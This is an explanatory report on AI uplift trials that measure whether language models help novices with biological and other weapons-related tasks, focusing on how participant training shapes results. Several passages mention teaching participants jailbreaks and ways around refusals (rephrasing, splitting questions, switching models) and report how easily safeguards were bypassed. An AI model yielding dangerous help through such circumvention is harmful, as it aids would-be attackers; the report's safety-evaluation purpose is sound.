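# Training participants to use AI before uplift trials

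## What is an uplift trial, and why would it train its participants?

An uplift trial is an experiment that measures how much access to an AI model improves people's performance on a task. The model is usually a large language model, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers give all participants the same task, let some of them use the model, limit the others to the tools they would otherwise have (normally a web browser and a search engine), and compare the results. Many of these trials study misuse, so the task stands in for something a malicious person might attempt, such as planning an attack or working through the laboratory steps for making a virus.

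An uplift trial randomly assigns participants to an AI group, which may use the model, or a control group, which may not. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 recommendations for such experiments, notes that people who choose to use AI tend to be more skilled or more motivated than people who don't. Anyone who simply compared users with non-users would mistake the effects of that skill and motivation for the model's help. Random assignment spreads both traits roughly evenly across the two groups, so if the AI group does clearly better, the model is the likely reason.

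*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with all of these parts. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to two groups for eight weeks of work in a real laboratory. The AI group could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The control group could use the internet with AI tools blocked. The preregistered main outcome was whether a participant completed three tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Four of the 77 people in the AI group completed all three, as did five of the 76 in the control group. All 153 took a four-hour course in using language models before the random assignment.

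Results like these feed into decisions about releasing models. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have all published safety frameworks that tie deployment to risk thresholds. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) sets out how a trial can show whether a model has crossed a threshold for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. It also reports a trial, run largely by Amazon staff on a model before its release, in which experts graded attack plans that non-experts had written with and without the model. The team confirmed a material increase only for radiological weapons, and used the findings in its decisions about safeguards and deployment. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) notes that the EU AI Act requires evaluations of the most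 advanced models, and that New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 require public reporting of safety evaluations. These laws cover evaluations in general, including uplift trials. An estimate that is too low could lead to the release of a dangerous model, and one that is too high could needlessly hold back a useful model.

### Uplift as a difference and as a ratio

Uplift is how much access to the model improves people's performance, compared with the tools they would otherwise have. It can be zero or negative. *Principles and Guidelines* prefers the neutral term "treatment effect" because "uplift" presupposes improvement. Paskov and colleagues keep "uplift" but call it a misnomer, since some studies find no improvement.

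There are several ways to put a number on it. Suppose, to invent a case, that each group has 100 people, and that 10 succeed in the control group and 20 in the AI group. The difference is 10 percentage points. The risk ratio is one success rate divided by the other: 20% over 10%, or 2. ("Risk" is a word from medicine, where the outcome is often an illness; here it just means the probability of success.)

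The odds ratio is a different quantity. Odds count the people who succeed for each person who fails. In the control group that is 10 against 90, or about 0.11, and in the AI group 20 against 80, or 0.25. Dividing the second by the first gives an odds ratio of 2.25. With $p_0$ for the control group's success rate and $p_1$ for the AI group's, the two ratios are related like this:

$$\text{odds ratio} = \text{risk ratio} \times \frac{1-p_0}{1-p_1}$$

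When success is rare in both groups, the last factor is close to 1 and the two ratios nearly agree. When success is common, they differ more because the AI group has few failures. If 40 people had succeeded in the control group and 80 in the AI group, the risk ratio would still be 2, but the odds ratio would be 6. The difference in success rates would be 40 percentage points instead of 10, which for most purposes is a far bigger effect.

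In Hong and colleagues' trial, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% of the control group. That result can be reported as a gap of 13.5 percentage points, a risk ratio of 1.25 or an odds ratio of about 1.8, and a headline writer could choose any of them. The paper reports risk ratios for finished tasks and odds ratios for progress through the intermediate steps, so the two sets of numbers are not directly comparable.

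For the main outcome, the risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are consistent with the model cutting novices' chances of success to about a quarter or multiplying them by about two and a half. The interval is so wide because only nine of the 153 participants finished.

### Three explanations of a poor score

If the AI group does no better than the control group, and the trial was large enough to rule out bad luck, the result could have three different causes. The model may be unable to help with the task. Its safeguards, the training and filters that make a model refuse or limit help with dangerous requests, may have stopped it from helping. Or the model would have helped, but the participants didn't know how to ask.

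McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) raise much the same problem in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. A developer's published report may leave it unclear whether a low score reflects the model's limits, a failure to test the safeguards hard enough, or weak elicitation. Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability through good prompts, suitable tools and persistence. McCaslin and colleagues are discussing benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions that a model answers with no participant involved. Researchers do the elicitation for benchmarks and can spend weeks on it, whereas an uplift trial relies on its participants, most of whom are not researchers. The trial's result therefore leaves out any ability that participants fail to draw out of the model.

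The distinction matters because how long the reassurance lasts depends on which explanation is correct. If the model cannot help, it lasts until a better model comes along. If safeguards prevented the model from helping, it lasts until somebody bypasses them. If the participants lacked skill, it lasts only until people learn, which they may do without any change to the model. Paskov and colleagues interviewed an expert from an AI company who made this last point about complete novices. The expert said that novices will show little uplift because "they don't know how to use the tool", but might succeed after six months of learning.

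Researchers can collect evidence on each explanation separately. They can measure the model's ability by its standalone score on the same task without a participant, count refusals in the conversation logs, and test how well participants use the model. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that, in a trial of biology tasks done on a computer, novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than the control group. However, the models working alone often beat the novices using them, and 89.6% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. These results suggest that novices lacked the skill to use the models' full ability, since refusals were seldom much of an obstacle.

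Often it is less clear whether the models or their users were the limit. Hong and colleagues found that the models frequently gave wrong DNA sequences and wrong materials for the assembly task, which looks like a limit of the models. They also found that 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture, in a study where much depended on judging by eye, and that looks like a limit of the users. Participants who used the models more heavily did no better at growing cells. Hong and colleagues take this as a sign that good use may require more prompting skill than their four-hour course taught. They may be right, but heavy use would also fail to help if the models had little to offer on that task, and we can't distinguish the two explanations from the usage figures alone.

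### What onboarding consists of

Training participants is a way of removing, or at least shrinking, the third explanation. Onboarding is everything a trial does before the task to prepare participants to use the model. It can have up to five parts:

- A tutorial explains what the model can do, how to phrase and refine a request, how to give it an image or a document, and how to catch answers that it has made up.
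- In practice sessions participants try this for themselves, on exercises that should not resemble the real task too closely.
- Written guidance is a sheet or booklet that they can keep beside them while they work.
- Advice on refusals covers what to do when the model declines: rephrase, give more context, break the question up, or try another model if the trial allows it.
- A competence check is a short test, given before the task, of whether participants can use the model as they were taught.

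Few people would object to a trial that showed participants where to type. Many would object to one that sat a virologist next to each of them. In between lies a scale:

| Preparation | What the participants get |
|---|---|
| None | Access to the model and a description of the task |
| Orientation | A few minutes on the interface and its main features |
| General tutorial | Instruction in asking, following up and checking answers, with examples from other subjects |
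| Tutorial with practice | The same, plus exercises, written guidance and a competence check |
| Task-specific preparation | Prompts or worked examples written for the task itself |
| Live expert coaching | A specialist who advises while the participant works |

The last two rows are coaching, meaning onboarding or live help that goes beyond general skills. Whether instruction counts as coaching depends mostly on its content, not its length. A single page of prompts for the task is coaching, because its author had to know which questions were worth asking, whereas a long course on phrasing questions is still general training. If a novice works from that page, the trial's estimate of the model's help will include the benefit of the author's expertise. Too little preparation makes the estimate too low.

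### Whose uplift?

How much onboarding is right depends on the trial's estimand, which is the exact effect it sets out to measure, including for which users and with how much preparation. According to *Principles and Guidelines*, a complete description of the estimand specifies the population, treatment, comparison and outcome, and researchers should write it down before they collect any data so that they don't drift towards whichever effect the data happen to favour. Onboarding affects the population by changing how skilled the users are. If only the AI group receives it, it also becomes part of the treatment, and the researchers measure the combined effect of the model and the course.

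A misuse trial could aim to measure one of three main effects. One is the effect on an ordinary user who gets access to the model without training and works out how to use it alone. A trial with this target should give little or no onboarding, since the more it teaches its participants, the less they resemble the people they represent. It should also count everyone in the AI group, including those who barely use the model, because many ordinary users will barely use it either.

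Another target is the effect on a practised user, somebody who has worked with such models for months. A trial can recruit such users or try to produce them with a tutorial, practice and a competence check. This effect is also a rough guide to the future. One person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues complained that people conflate how well users do a task with AI now and how well they would do it a few years after a model's launch, once they had become much better at using it. Safety decisions often depend on that later performance, which a trial on today's beginners does not measure.

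A motivated actor is someone who wants to cause harm and will spend weeks or months learning to use the tools. Studies can't recruit such people, so students and professionals stand in for them, and onboarding has to teach in hours or days what a motivated actor would learn over a much longer time. This includes ways around refusals and, some would say, coaching. The average participant's result may be the wrong measure here. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) gives the example of a highly dedicated actor with only a 1% chance of giving up after a recent failure, and suggests an AI group of at least 100 people so that researchers have some chance of seeing a success that occurs about once in a hundred tries.

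The label "non-expert" does not specify which of these people a trial has studied. Gupta and colleagues define it carefully, with a maximum of relevant coursework for each type of weapon and a minimum for all but nuclear weapons. But coursework in chemistry does not show how well someone can use a chatbot, so two trials could use the same definition and still recruit very different users. Hong and colleagues measured the effect of mid-2025 models on novices who had received four hours of training, and they caution that their result may not be suitable as an estimate of the worst case.

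## What training have published uplift trials given?

For an appendix to their reporting standard, McCaslin and colleagues interviewed several experts with first-hand experience of uplift trials in chemistry and biology. Most thought that participants should have some training, or already know the tools, when a trial aims to measure the most a model could help anyone. Several said that the AI group's results depend a good deal on how well its members use AI tools. Some participants don't realise, for example, that they can send a chatbot a photograph of their laboratory work and ask what went wrong.

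Many of the experts also said they had seen AI groups use the models less than the researchers expected. Some thought an AI group could instead rely on the models too much and forget that it still had internet access.

McCaslin and colleagues advise researchers to disclose what training they gave participants, how much experience with AI the participants already had, which models the AI group could use, whether safeguards were on, and what extra tools they supplied. They call this guidance preliminary, and it is not binding. Their 28 scoring criteria cover only benchmarks, so a developer who publishes nothing about participants' training loses no points.

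Three trials have public accounts detailed enough to compare with this advice: the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, the computer-based trial by Zhang's team, and an older trial in OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). Hong and colleagues gave every participant a course, and so did OpenAI. Zhang's team describe no course, and they report by far the largest effect.

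### Two courses with different aims

Hong and colleagues designed a four-hour course that aimed to give all participants a common level of familiarity with language models. It covered good practice and prompt engineering, which means wording requests so that a model answers well. Participants worked at their own pace through interactive exercises on giving a model images, having it read documents and guarding against made-up answers. They also received written guides to prompting. The exercises used generic scenarios close to biology, included no examples from the study itself and favoured no company's product.

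The course took about four hours, and the trial then ran for 156 hours, in 39 laboratory sessions of four hours each. In the laboratory, participants got safety training and an objective for each task, such as keeping human cells alive through three rounds of transfer to fresh dishes, but no instructions for reaching it. They had to pick their materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. Hong and colleagues forbade homework, and the AI group could use the models only during sessions, so after the course participants could learn more about the models only while trying to do laboratory work.

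New models also came out during the trial. The AI group got GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the trial ended. A vendor-neutral course suits such a trial because general habits carry over from one model to the next, but it can't teach the peculiarities of a model released six weeks later.

OpenAI's researchers had the more ambitious aim of drawing out everything GPT-4 could do, and a training course was one of their methods. They recruited 50 biology experts with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. Half of each group could use GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half could use only the internet. Everyone then did five written tasks, one for each stage in creating a biological threat, in a supervised session of up to five hours.

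Biosecurity specialists at the firm Gryphon Scientific delivered the training, and OpenAI wrote the part about language models. That part advised participants to ask the model to show its work step by step, to ask for evidence for its conclusions, and to tell it to say "I don't know" when it was unsure. It warned them about common failures, such as made-up answers, and taught common jailbreaks, which are ways to get a model to answer requests that its safeguards would normally block. Participants had time to try out the models and could ask staff from both organizations questions.

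Some of this advice is out of date. Users in early 2024 often had to ask a model to reason in steps, whereas developers now train "thinking" models to do so without being asked, as Zhang's team point out. The advice to ask for evidence has held up better, but participants also needed to check the evidence, because one version of GPT-4 in OpenAI's trial sometimes cited sources that did not exist, complete with web addresses.

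A course meant to bring everyone to a common level succeeds if experienced and inexperienced users start the trial roughly equal, even if none of them is very good. But a course meant to draw out a model's full ability has to make participants good at using it, and it's hard to know when it has succeeded. Hong and colleagues designed their course for the first purpose. When the AI group did no better than the control group on the main outcome, the researchers then asked whether participants had enough skill to draw out the model's full ability.

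### What the participants achieved

Only nine people completed all three core tasks in Hong and colleagues' trial, 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the control group. Based on pilot simulations, the researchers had planned for 40.4% of the AI group and 18.8% of the control group to do so. Subject experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) had forecast 27% for the AI group and 12% for the control group.

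The trial had so few successes that it would probably have missed the effect if access to the models had doubled the odds of success. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

The individual tasks look a little better for the AI group. The nonprofit that ran the trial gives the rates in a plain-language summary, Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*:

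| Task | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing virus particles (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |

None of these gaps is statistically significant among all 153 participants, though the gap in growing cells comes closest. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 79.7% of the AI group and 62.5% of the control group succeeded at growing cells, a statistically significant difference. That comparison deserves less weight than the main result because it leaves out everyone who dropped out and is one of several the researchers ran.

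The AI group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average. Hong and colleagues split the four later tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group completed each step except the last one in assembling DNA. Access to the models seems to have helped people start tasks and get further in them, even when few in either group finished.

Because there was so little data, the researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical analysis that they added after the trial. They estimated that access to AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42. If the analysis is sound, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval). They also estimated an 85.5% probability that access helps at all.

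Hong and colleagues argue that the top of that interval rules out an average uplift of more than about 2.6 times. This limit applies to novices who took a four-hour course and then used the models as these participants did. A better-trained group might exceed it, but the trial can't show whether it would, because every participant took the same course.

In OpenAI's trial, participants did slightly better with GPT-4. Accuracy, on a ten-point scale, rose by 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 for the students, and completeness rose by 0.82 and 0.41 respectively. None of the differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

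The experts had a research-only version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions without refusing, while the students had the standard version with its safeguards. The students had learned some jailbreaks in training but still spent, in OpenAI's words, "a non-trivial amount of time" trying to get around those safeguards. About 10% of the students' conversations contained a refusal or, occasionally, a technical error that looked like one, compared with about 1% of the experts' conversations. The students' smaller gain may therefore reflect refusals as much as any lack of skill.

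### Did the participants use what they had learned?

Neither trial can show what effect its course had, because every participant took the course. The best indirect evidence is Hong and colleagues' logs of how participants used the models.

The AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but some people hardly used the models, while the heaviest user used 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments in which models process text). Although the course included an exercise on sending pictures to the models, 40% of the AI group never sent one.

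That 40% is probably too high, because Hong and colleagues could count uploads only to the OpenAI and Google models. The records from Claude, which accounted for about a quarter of all the text the AI group generated, did not include files, so anyone who sent pictures only to Claude was counted as never having sent one. Still, some people certainly ignored the feature. Perhaps generic exercises did not carry over to working with a dish of cells several weeks later, or perhaps people tried other ways of getting an answer and found them good enough. Sending more pictures was not associated with greater success at growing cells. The odds ratio for success was 0.95 per standard deviation of extra uploads (95% confidence interval 0.59 to 1.52).

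The finding that heavier users did no better at growing cells is less certain than it sounds. For each standard deviation of extra use, the odds of success were 1.39 times as high, with an interval from 0.71 to 2.73. Hong and colleagues say that this "argues against a simple dose-response relationship", in which more use of a model would bring more success. But the evidence against one is weak, because the interval includes both no effect and more than a doubling of the odds. People also chose how much to use the models, and those whose cells kept dying had more to ask about, which could hide a benefit.

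Hong and colleagues suspect that their course taught too little prompting skill, and they suggest "stronger and more frequent" training for future trials. The case for more frequent training is easier to make. The RNA measurement task did not open until session 23, in the trial's fifth week and long after the course, and the two new models came later still. Between weeks 2 and 8, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping them, while the control group became more convinced that models would have helped. A refresher halfway through could have reached people who were giving up on the tools.

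They may have been right to give up. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. In the DNA assembly task, the AI group first requested materials sooner than the control group, but it requested the correct materials at about the same rate. Stronger training would improve that rate only if the models could have given the right answer to better questions.

If skill with AI mattered a great deal, people who had used it a lot before a trial should have gained more from it. Hong and colleagues found no sign of this. Within their AI group, each additional standard deviation of self-reported experience was associated with 0.78 times the odds of growing cells, with an interval from 0.46 to 1.31. In OpenAI's trial, about half of the students used language models every day, but very few of the experts did. The researchers had worried that this would affect the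 results. They found no effect of experience on average accuracy, but they had too few people at each level of experience to draw a firm conclusion.

The lack of a link between earlier AI experience and results may mean that the training worked. Hong and colleagues wanted to give everyone a common starting point, and if they succeeded, earlier experience should stop mattering. It's also possible that everyday use, much of it presumably for essays and emails, teaches little that helps in a laboratory. In that case, we can't infer anything about the course from the missing link, and people with more practice of the right kind might still do better.

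OpenAI also recorded both of the mistakes that McCaslin and colleagues' interviewees described. Although everyone had taken the course, a small but noticeable share of the GPT-4 group never used the model, and others used nothing else. OpenAI had told participants to use whatever source they found most helpful and did not push them further. It accepts that its results may therefore understate what GPT-4 could do, but adds that real attackers might also wrongly dismiss the tool. That defence is fair if the trial is about typical users, but poor if the aim is to draw out the model's full ability, which was OpenAI's stated reason for training participants.

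### Experience in place of a course

Zhang's team do not seem to have run a training course. Their published procedure for each task starts with opening the question, a notes file and a timer, and includes no tutorial. They encouraged the AI group to use the models, but advised them to make sparing use of Gemini Deep Research, a Google tool that writes long research reports, and limited them to one Deep Research request an hour. They describe no other advice on using the tools.

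Many participants instead had experience with AI. Some had already done prompt engineering or worked on evaluating language models, and the sample ranged from undergraduates to expert red teamers, people who test models by trying to make them misbehave. Most of those who did the written tasks were in-person staff on hourly pay, with no bonus for good answers. Some of McCaslin and colleagues' interviewees had warned about recruiting an organisation's own employees, since staff at AI companies may have more technical skill than many would-be attackers. The participants in this trial were novices in biology, but an unknown share of them already had experience with AI.

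The trial had two cohorts. In the first, ten people, most with degrees in subjects such as English, film or psychology, answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, with access to AI models for some questions and not others. In the second, 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds and some programming experience worked on long coding problems, usually one each, either with the models throughout or without them. Time limits ranged from 1.5 hours for the shorter questions to 13 hours for a virology design problem. Participants with AI access could choose among several leading models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, once it came out, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and could check one model's answer against another's.

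This design gave the ten people in the first cohort far more practice than a tutorial could, and they got it while the researchers were already collecting results. The cohort had 206 questions, and most were answered by two different people, so each person answered nearly 40. If they had the models for about half, each person worked through about 20 hard biology questions with AI during the trial.

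The team's headline figure, that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, is an odds ratio (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), not a ratio of accuracy rates. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. This is still a large effect, and the confidence interval lies well above 1.

The trial without a course found the most uplift, but that doesn't show that courses are useless. Zhang's participants answered questions at a computer, while Hong and colleagues' participants had to keep cells alive by hand, and this difference could easily account for the whole gap in uplift. The finding also doesn't represent complete beginners, because many participants may have had practice before they started. The trial can't show whether a course would have raised the 17%.

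One task in the trial suggests that background reading can shrink uplift. Before the virology design problem, everyone received the scientific paper describing the method behind it and had up to two hours to study it. The control group then averaged 0.582 and the AI group 0.534, a difference well within chance. Zhang's team suspect that the paper provided some of the help the models would otherwise have given, because participants no longer had to find the key source themselves. Teaching participants the subject helps the control group too, unlike teaching them to use a model.

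### What the accounts leave out

The table compares the three trials on the points that McCaslin and colleagues want researchers to disclose.

| Trial | Hours of training | Content | Who received it | Safeguards | Missing from the account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 4, before assignment | Prompting, images, documents, made-up answers; generic exercises and written guides | Both groups | Safety classifiers off | Any test of what people had learned |
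| Zhang | No course described | None described, beyond encouragement to use the models | Nobody, though some had experience with prompting | On | How many had that experience, and in which group |
| OpenAI | Not given | Prompting, jailbreaks, made-up answers; practice and live questions | Both groups | Off for experts, on for students | Length of the course, and whether it came before assignment |

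Hong and colleagues come closest to following the advice. They asked participants about earlier experience with AI, and they report the length, content and timing of the course and the names of the models. They also report that the models ran without safety classifiers, the separate filters that block dangerous requests and answers. Turning these off removes one source of refusals, but a model can still refuse because its developers trained it to. They don't report a competence check, so a reader can't tell how many participants could do what the course taught by the end of it.

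One line in their methods could also mislead readers. It describes the AI group as having the internet, the models and training in using them, and the control group as having only the internet, but both groups took the course. The trial therefore measures the effect of access to the models among people who have had the training, not the combined effect of access and training.

Readers of OpenAI's trial can't tell whether the training course took twenty minutes or an afternoon, and another team could not repeat it. This matters when people compare results. RAND, a policy research organisation, concluded from its own red-team study that language models did not at that time increase access to information about biological attacks. OpenAI, which had found a small gain, suggested several reasons for the difference: its experts used a model that did not refuse, its sample was larger, its scoring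 rules were different, and its participants worked alone on much shorter tasks. OpenAI did not list training, even though it had argued that training was necessary to bring out everything the model could do.

Anthropic has run trials in which novices tried to plan how to acquire biological weapons. Zhang's team reports that these trials found notable uplift from Claude 3.7 and Claude 4, which contributed to stricter safety measures for Claude Opus 4. The team also criticizes earlier uplift studies for having samples as small as eight to ten people. In a group that size, one or two people who already use chatbots well could noticeably change the average. McCaslin and colleagues cite Anthropic's Claude 4 trial as a valuable test whose value "may be limited if third parties cannot scrutinize the methodology used".

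Disclosure will matter more as researchers repeat these trials. Active Site plans to rerun its laboratory trial to track changes in both the models and their users' skills. If the next round includes a longer course, as Hong and colleagues suggest, and the AI group does better than before, the improvement could come from newer models, users' greater familiarity with them, or the course. Giving some participants the old four-hour course would at least show how much the extra training contributed.

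## Does a prompting tutorial change how much people gain from AI?

To measure a tutorial's effect, researchers have to give every participant the model and randomly choose who gets the tutorial. Hong and colleagues could not do this because all 153 of their participants took the same course before the trial. A few researchers outside biosecurity have done it, mostly with office workers and students. They found gains on some tasks, but in one case the tutorial seems to have made people perform worse.

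### Consultants with a prompting overview

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2026) reports an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Although the article is recent, the experiment took place in 2023 and used that April's version of GPT-4, which OpenAI has long since replaced.

Everyone first did a task without AI as a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to no AI, GPT-4, or GPT-4 with a "prompt engineering overview", a set of videos and documents that explained and illustrated good ways of using the model. The article does not give the overview's length. To motivate people, the best performers were mentioned to their supervisors and the worst lost credit towards their bonuses.

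The researchers had also randomly assigned the consultants to two kinds of work. One group of 385 developed a new shoe for a neglected market in 18 steps, including brainstorming, market analysis and a press release. GPT-4 could do this work well from simple prompts. The other 373 advised a fictional company on which of its brands had the most potential for growth. Their spreadsheet looked complete, but interviews with company insiders contained details that changed the answer, and GPT-4 tended to reach the wrong conclusion when someone just pasted everything in.

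| Outcome | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe task: quality, out of 10 | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Shoe task: steps completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Brand task: correct answers | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Brand task: average time | 38 min | 31 min | 26 min |
| Brand task: coherence of the memo, out of 10 | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |

On the shoe task, the overview added about 0.18 points to the quality of GPT-4 users' work. If the overview had no effect, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 1.4% of the time (p = 0.014). GPT-4 alone added 1.31 points, so the overview increased the gain from the model by about 13%. When graders with experience in shoe design marked the same answers, the overview's advantage was a little smaller and the evidence for it was weaker (p = 0.07 in the simplest analysis). The overview had no clear effect on how many steps people finished.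 Overall, it probably had a small benefit.

On the brand task, access to GPT-4 lowered the share of correct answers by 14 percentage points without the overview and by 24 with it. The difference between the two GPT-4 groups is less certain than the one on the shoe task, since chance would produce a gap that large about 8% of the time. It also comes from a single task, so we can't tell how often a tutorial would make people do worse.

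The overview may have helped with shoes and hurt with brands because it led consultants to rely more on GPT-4. In an MIT Sloan article, Dell'Acqua says that people working on the brand problem would "kind of switch off their brains and follow what AI recommends". A tutorial full of good examples could easily encourage that habit. Relying more on the model improves the work when its answer is good, but it also means checking less, which hurts when the answer is wrong. Consultants with the overview finished the brand task almost five minutes sooner than those who had only GPT-4, which fits this explanation. The shoe task fits less well, because consultants with the overview took about four minutes longer to reach the last question, although that difference could be chance.

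GPT-4 also made people's memos more coherent and persuasive, even when their recommendation was wrong, so a consultant reviewing a wrong answer would have seen little in the writing to make them doubt it. The researchers did not randomly vary how much people relied on the model, so over-reliance is only a plausible interpretation.

Training lowered measured uplift on the brand task. The same could happen in a laboratory trial wherever the models are unreliable. Hong and colleagues found that the models often gave wrong DNA sequences. A tutorial that made novices more willing to trust those sequences might have left them worse off, while one that taught them to check sequences might have left them better off.

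### Law students who could ignore the model

Of the consultants with access to GPT-4, 97.6% used it at least once, so the overview can't have worked by persuading people to try it. *Training for Technology* (Chen and Bao, 2026) studied people who were much more reluctant to use AI. It randomly assigned 164 law students to take an exam with no AI, with optional access to a language model, or with the same access after about ten minutes of training. The exam was an issue-spotting test, in which students identify the legal questions raised by a set of facts.

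Among students with access to the model, 41% of those who had the training used it, compared with 26% of those who did not. The trained students scored 0.27 grade points higher than the untrained ones (p = 0.027), about a third of a letter grade. Access without training did not improve scores, and students who had it wrote shorter answers than students with no AI.

That is a big return on ten minutes, and it may be too big. Chen and Bao estimate that the training worked mainly by getting more students to use the model, and much less by helping them use it better, though they caution that their confidence intervals are wide. But the 0.27 is an average over everyone in the group, and the training added only 15 users per hundred students. If the whole effect came through those extra users, each of them must have gained

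$$\frac{0.27}{0.41-0.26} = 1.8 \text{ grade points,}$$

which is nearly two letter grades. That's hard to believe, especially as the 26% who used the model without training did not lift their group's average. Either the training also helped students who would have used the model anyway, or the true effect is smaller than 0.27. The p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.03 to 0.51, and at the bottom of that range each extra user would need to have gained only 0.2 grade points.

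The experiment still shows how much can depend on whether people use the model at all. A trial's measured uplift is roughly the share of the AI group that uses the model, multiplied by those users' average gain. If new users gain as much as existing ones, raising use from 26% to 41% increases measured uplift by more than half, even if nobody's prompting improves. Some of the GPT-4 group in OpenAI's trial never used the model, so getting them to use it could have raised measured uplift in the same way.

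### Weaker and indirect tests

Other experiments compare guided with unguided use of AI, but many of them measure what people learned, which is different from what they can do with the model in front of them. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a summary of randomised studies, describes one in which 95 undergraduates reviewed material on construction engineering. Some had an AI assistant, some had the assistant and a structured framework for prompting it, and the rest had only lecture slides. On a test taken afterwards without AI, the guided group scored 0.86 standard deviations above the slides group, and the unguided group only 0.09 above it. (A standard deviation is a measure of how widely scores are spread, and 0.86 is a large effect in education.)

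The construction study shows that guided students learned more about construction, but we can't infer from it how they would have done with the assistant still open. It therefore doesn't prove that guidance multiplies the benefit of AI nearly tenfold, particularly for participants in an uplift trial, who keep the model throughout. A model can improve performance without improving learning. Another study in the same summary followed 69 children and teenagers who were learning to program, some of them with OpenAI's Codex, a model that writes code. Those with Codex outperformed the others by 1.67 standard deviations while they had it, but did no better on a test without it immediately afterwards.

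*Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand, 2026) measured task performance. Anand chose people who resembled workers early in their careers and randomly assigned them to teach themselves a technical subject with either a language model or traditional resources. The model helped on average, but some people gained far more than others. Grades and prior knowledge did not predict who would gain, but skill at drawing out, filtering and verifying the model's answers did. Anand calls this skill AI Interaction Competence.

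This skill is not the same as the self-reported experience that made no difference in Hong and colleagues' trial, since somebody can use a chatbot every day without learning to verify an answer. Anand recommends that firms pair access with short training in this skill. But his experiment did not randomly assign it, so the people who had it may also have been more careful or persistent, which a short course would not make them.

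A small study of journalists is less encouraging. In *The Effect of Education in Prompt Engineering*, Bashardoust, Feng and colleagues (2026) had 29 journalists write social media posts about scientific research with ChatGPT-3.5, before and after in-person training. Afterwards they felt more expert but found the model less helpful. Experts' opinions of the posts varied with task difficulty, and the effects on readers were mixed. The study had no untrained control group, so practice could account for some of the changes. ChatGPT-3.5 was also much weaker than any model a trial would use today, and the training may have taught the journalists how weak it was.

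Some larger experiments can't show whether a tutorial changes how much people gain from AI, because all their participants got some instruction. *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of training among 388 employees of a retailer, and *Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (2026) compared four formats of instruction in a university programming course.

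### Two trials of doctors

Two medical trials are weaker evidence for training than they first appear. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) tested 50 doctors who had received no training in prompting. Each had an hour to work through up to six written cases using the usual references, with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, gives an adjusted difference of 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the doctors with GPT-4 took 519 seconds per case and the others 565, a difference that could also be due to chance.

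GPT-4 working alone on the same cases had a median score of 92%, so it could give many correct answers that the doctors using it either didn't get or didn't believe. Goh and colleagues suggested that the doctors may have prompted badly, stuck to their first impressions or dismissed correct suggestions, but did not test these explanations.

In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, Qazi and colleagues recruited 60 licensed doctors in Pakistan between December 2024 and May 2025, trained them all, and then gave some of them GPT-4o. The training took 20 hours and covered how to recognise the model's mistakes, according to LUMS, the Lahore university where some of the researchers work. Among the 58 doctors in the published results, those with GPT-4o scored 71% on average, compared with 43% for those using only conventional online resources.

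With no training, then, AI added 2 points, and with 20 hours of training it added 28. It would be easy to credit the course with the other 26. But the scores can be rearranged to show where those 26 points come from:

$$(71-43)-(76-74) = (71-76)+(74-43) = -5+31 = 26$$

In Qazi and colleagues' trial in Pakistan, the trained doctors with AI scored 5 points lower than the untrained doctors with AI in Goh and colleagues' trial. The doctors without AI scored 31 points lower than those in Goh's trial. The larger uplift in Qazi's trial therefore comes entirely from its control group's low score.

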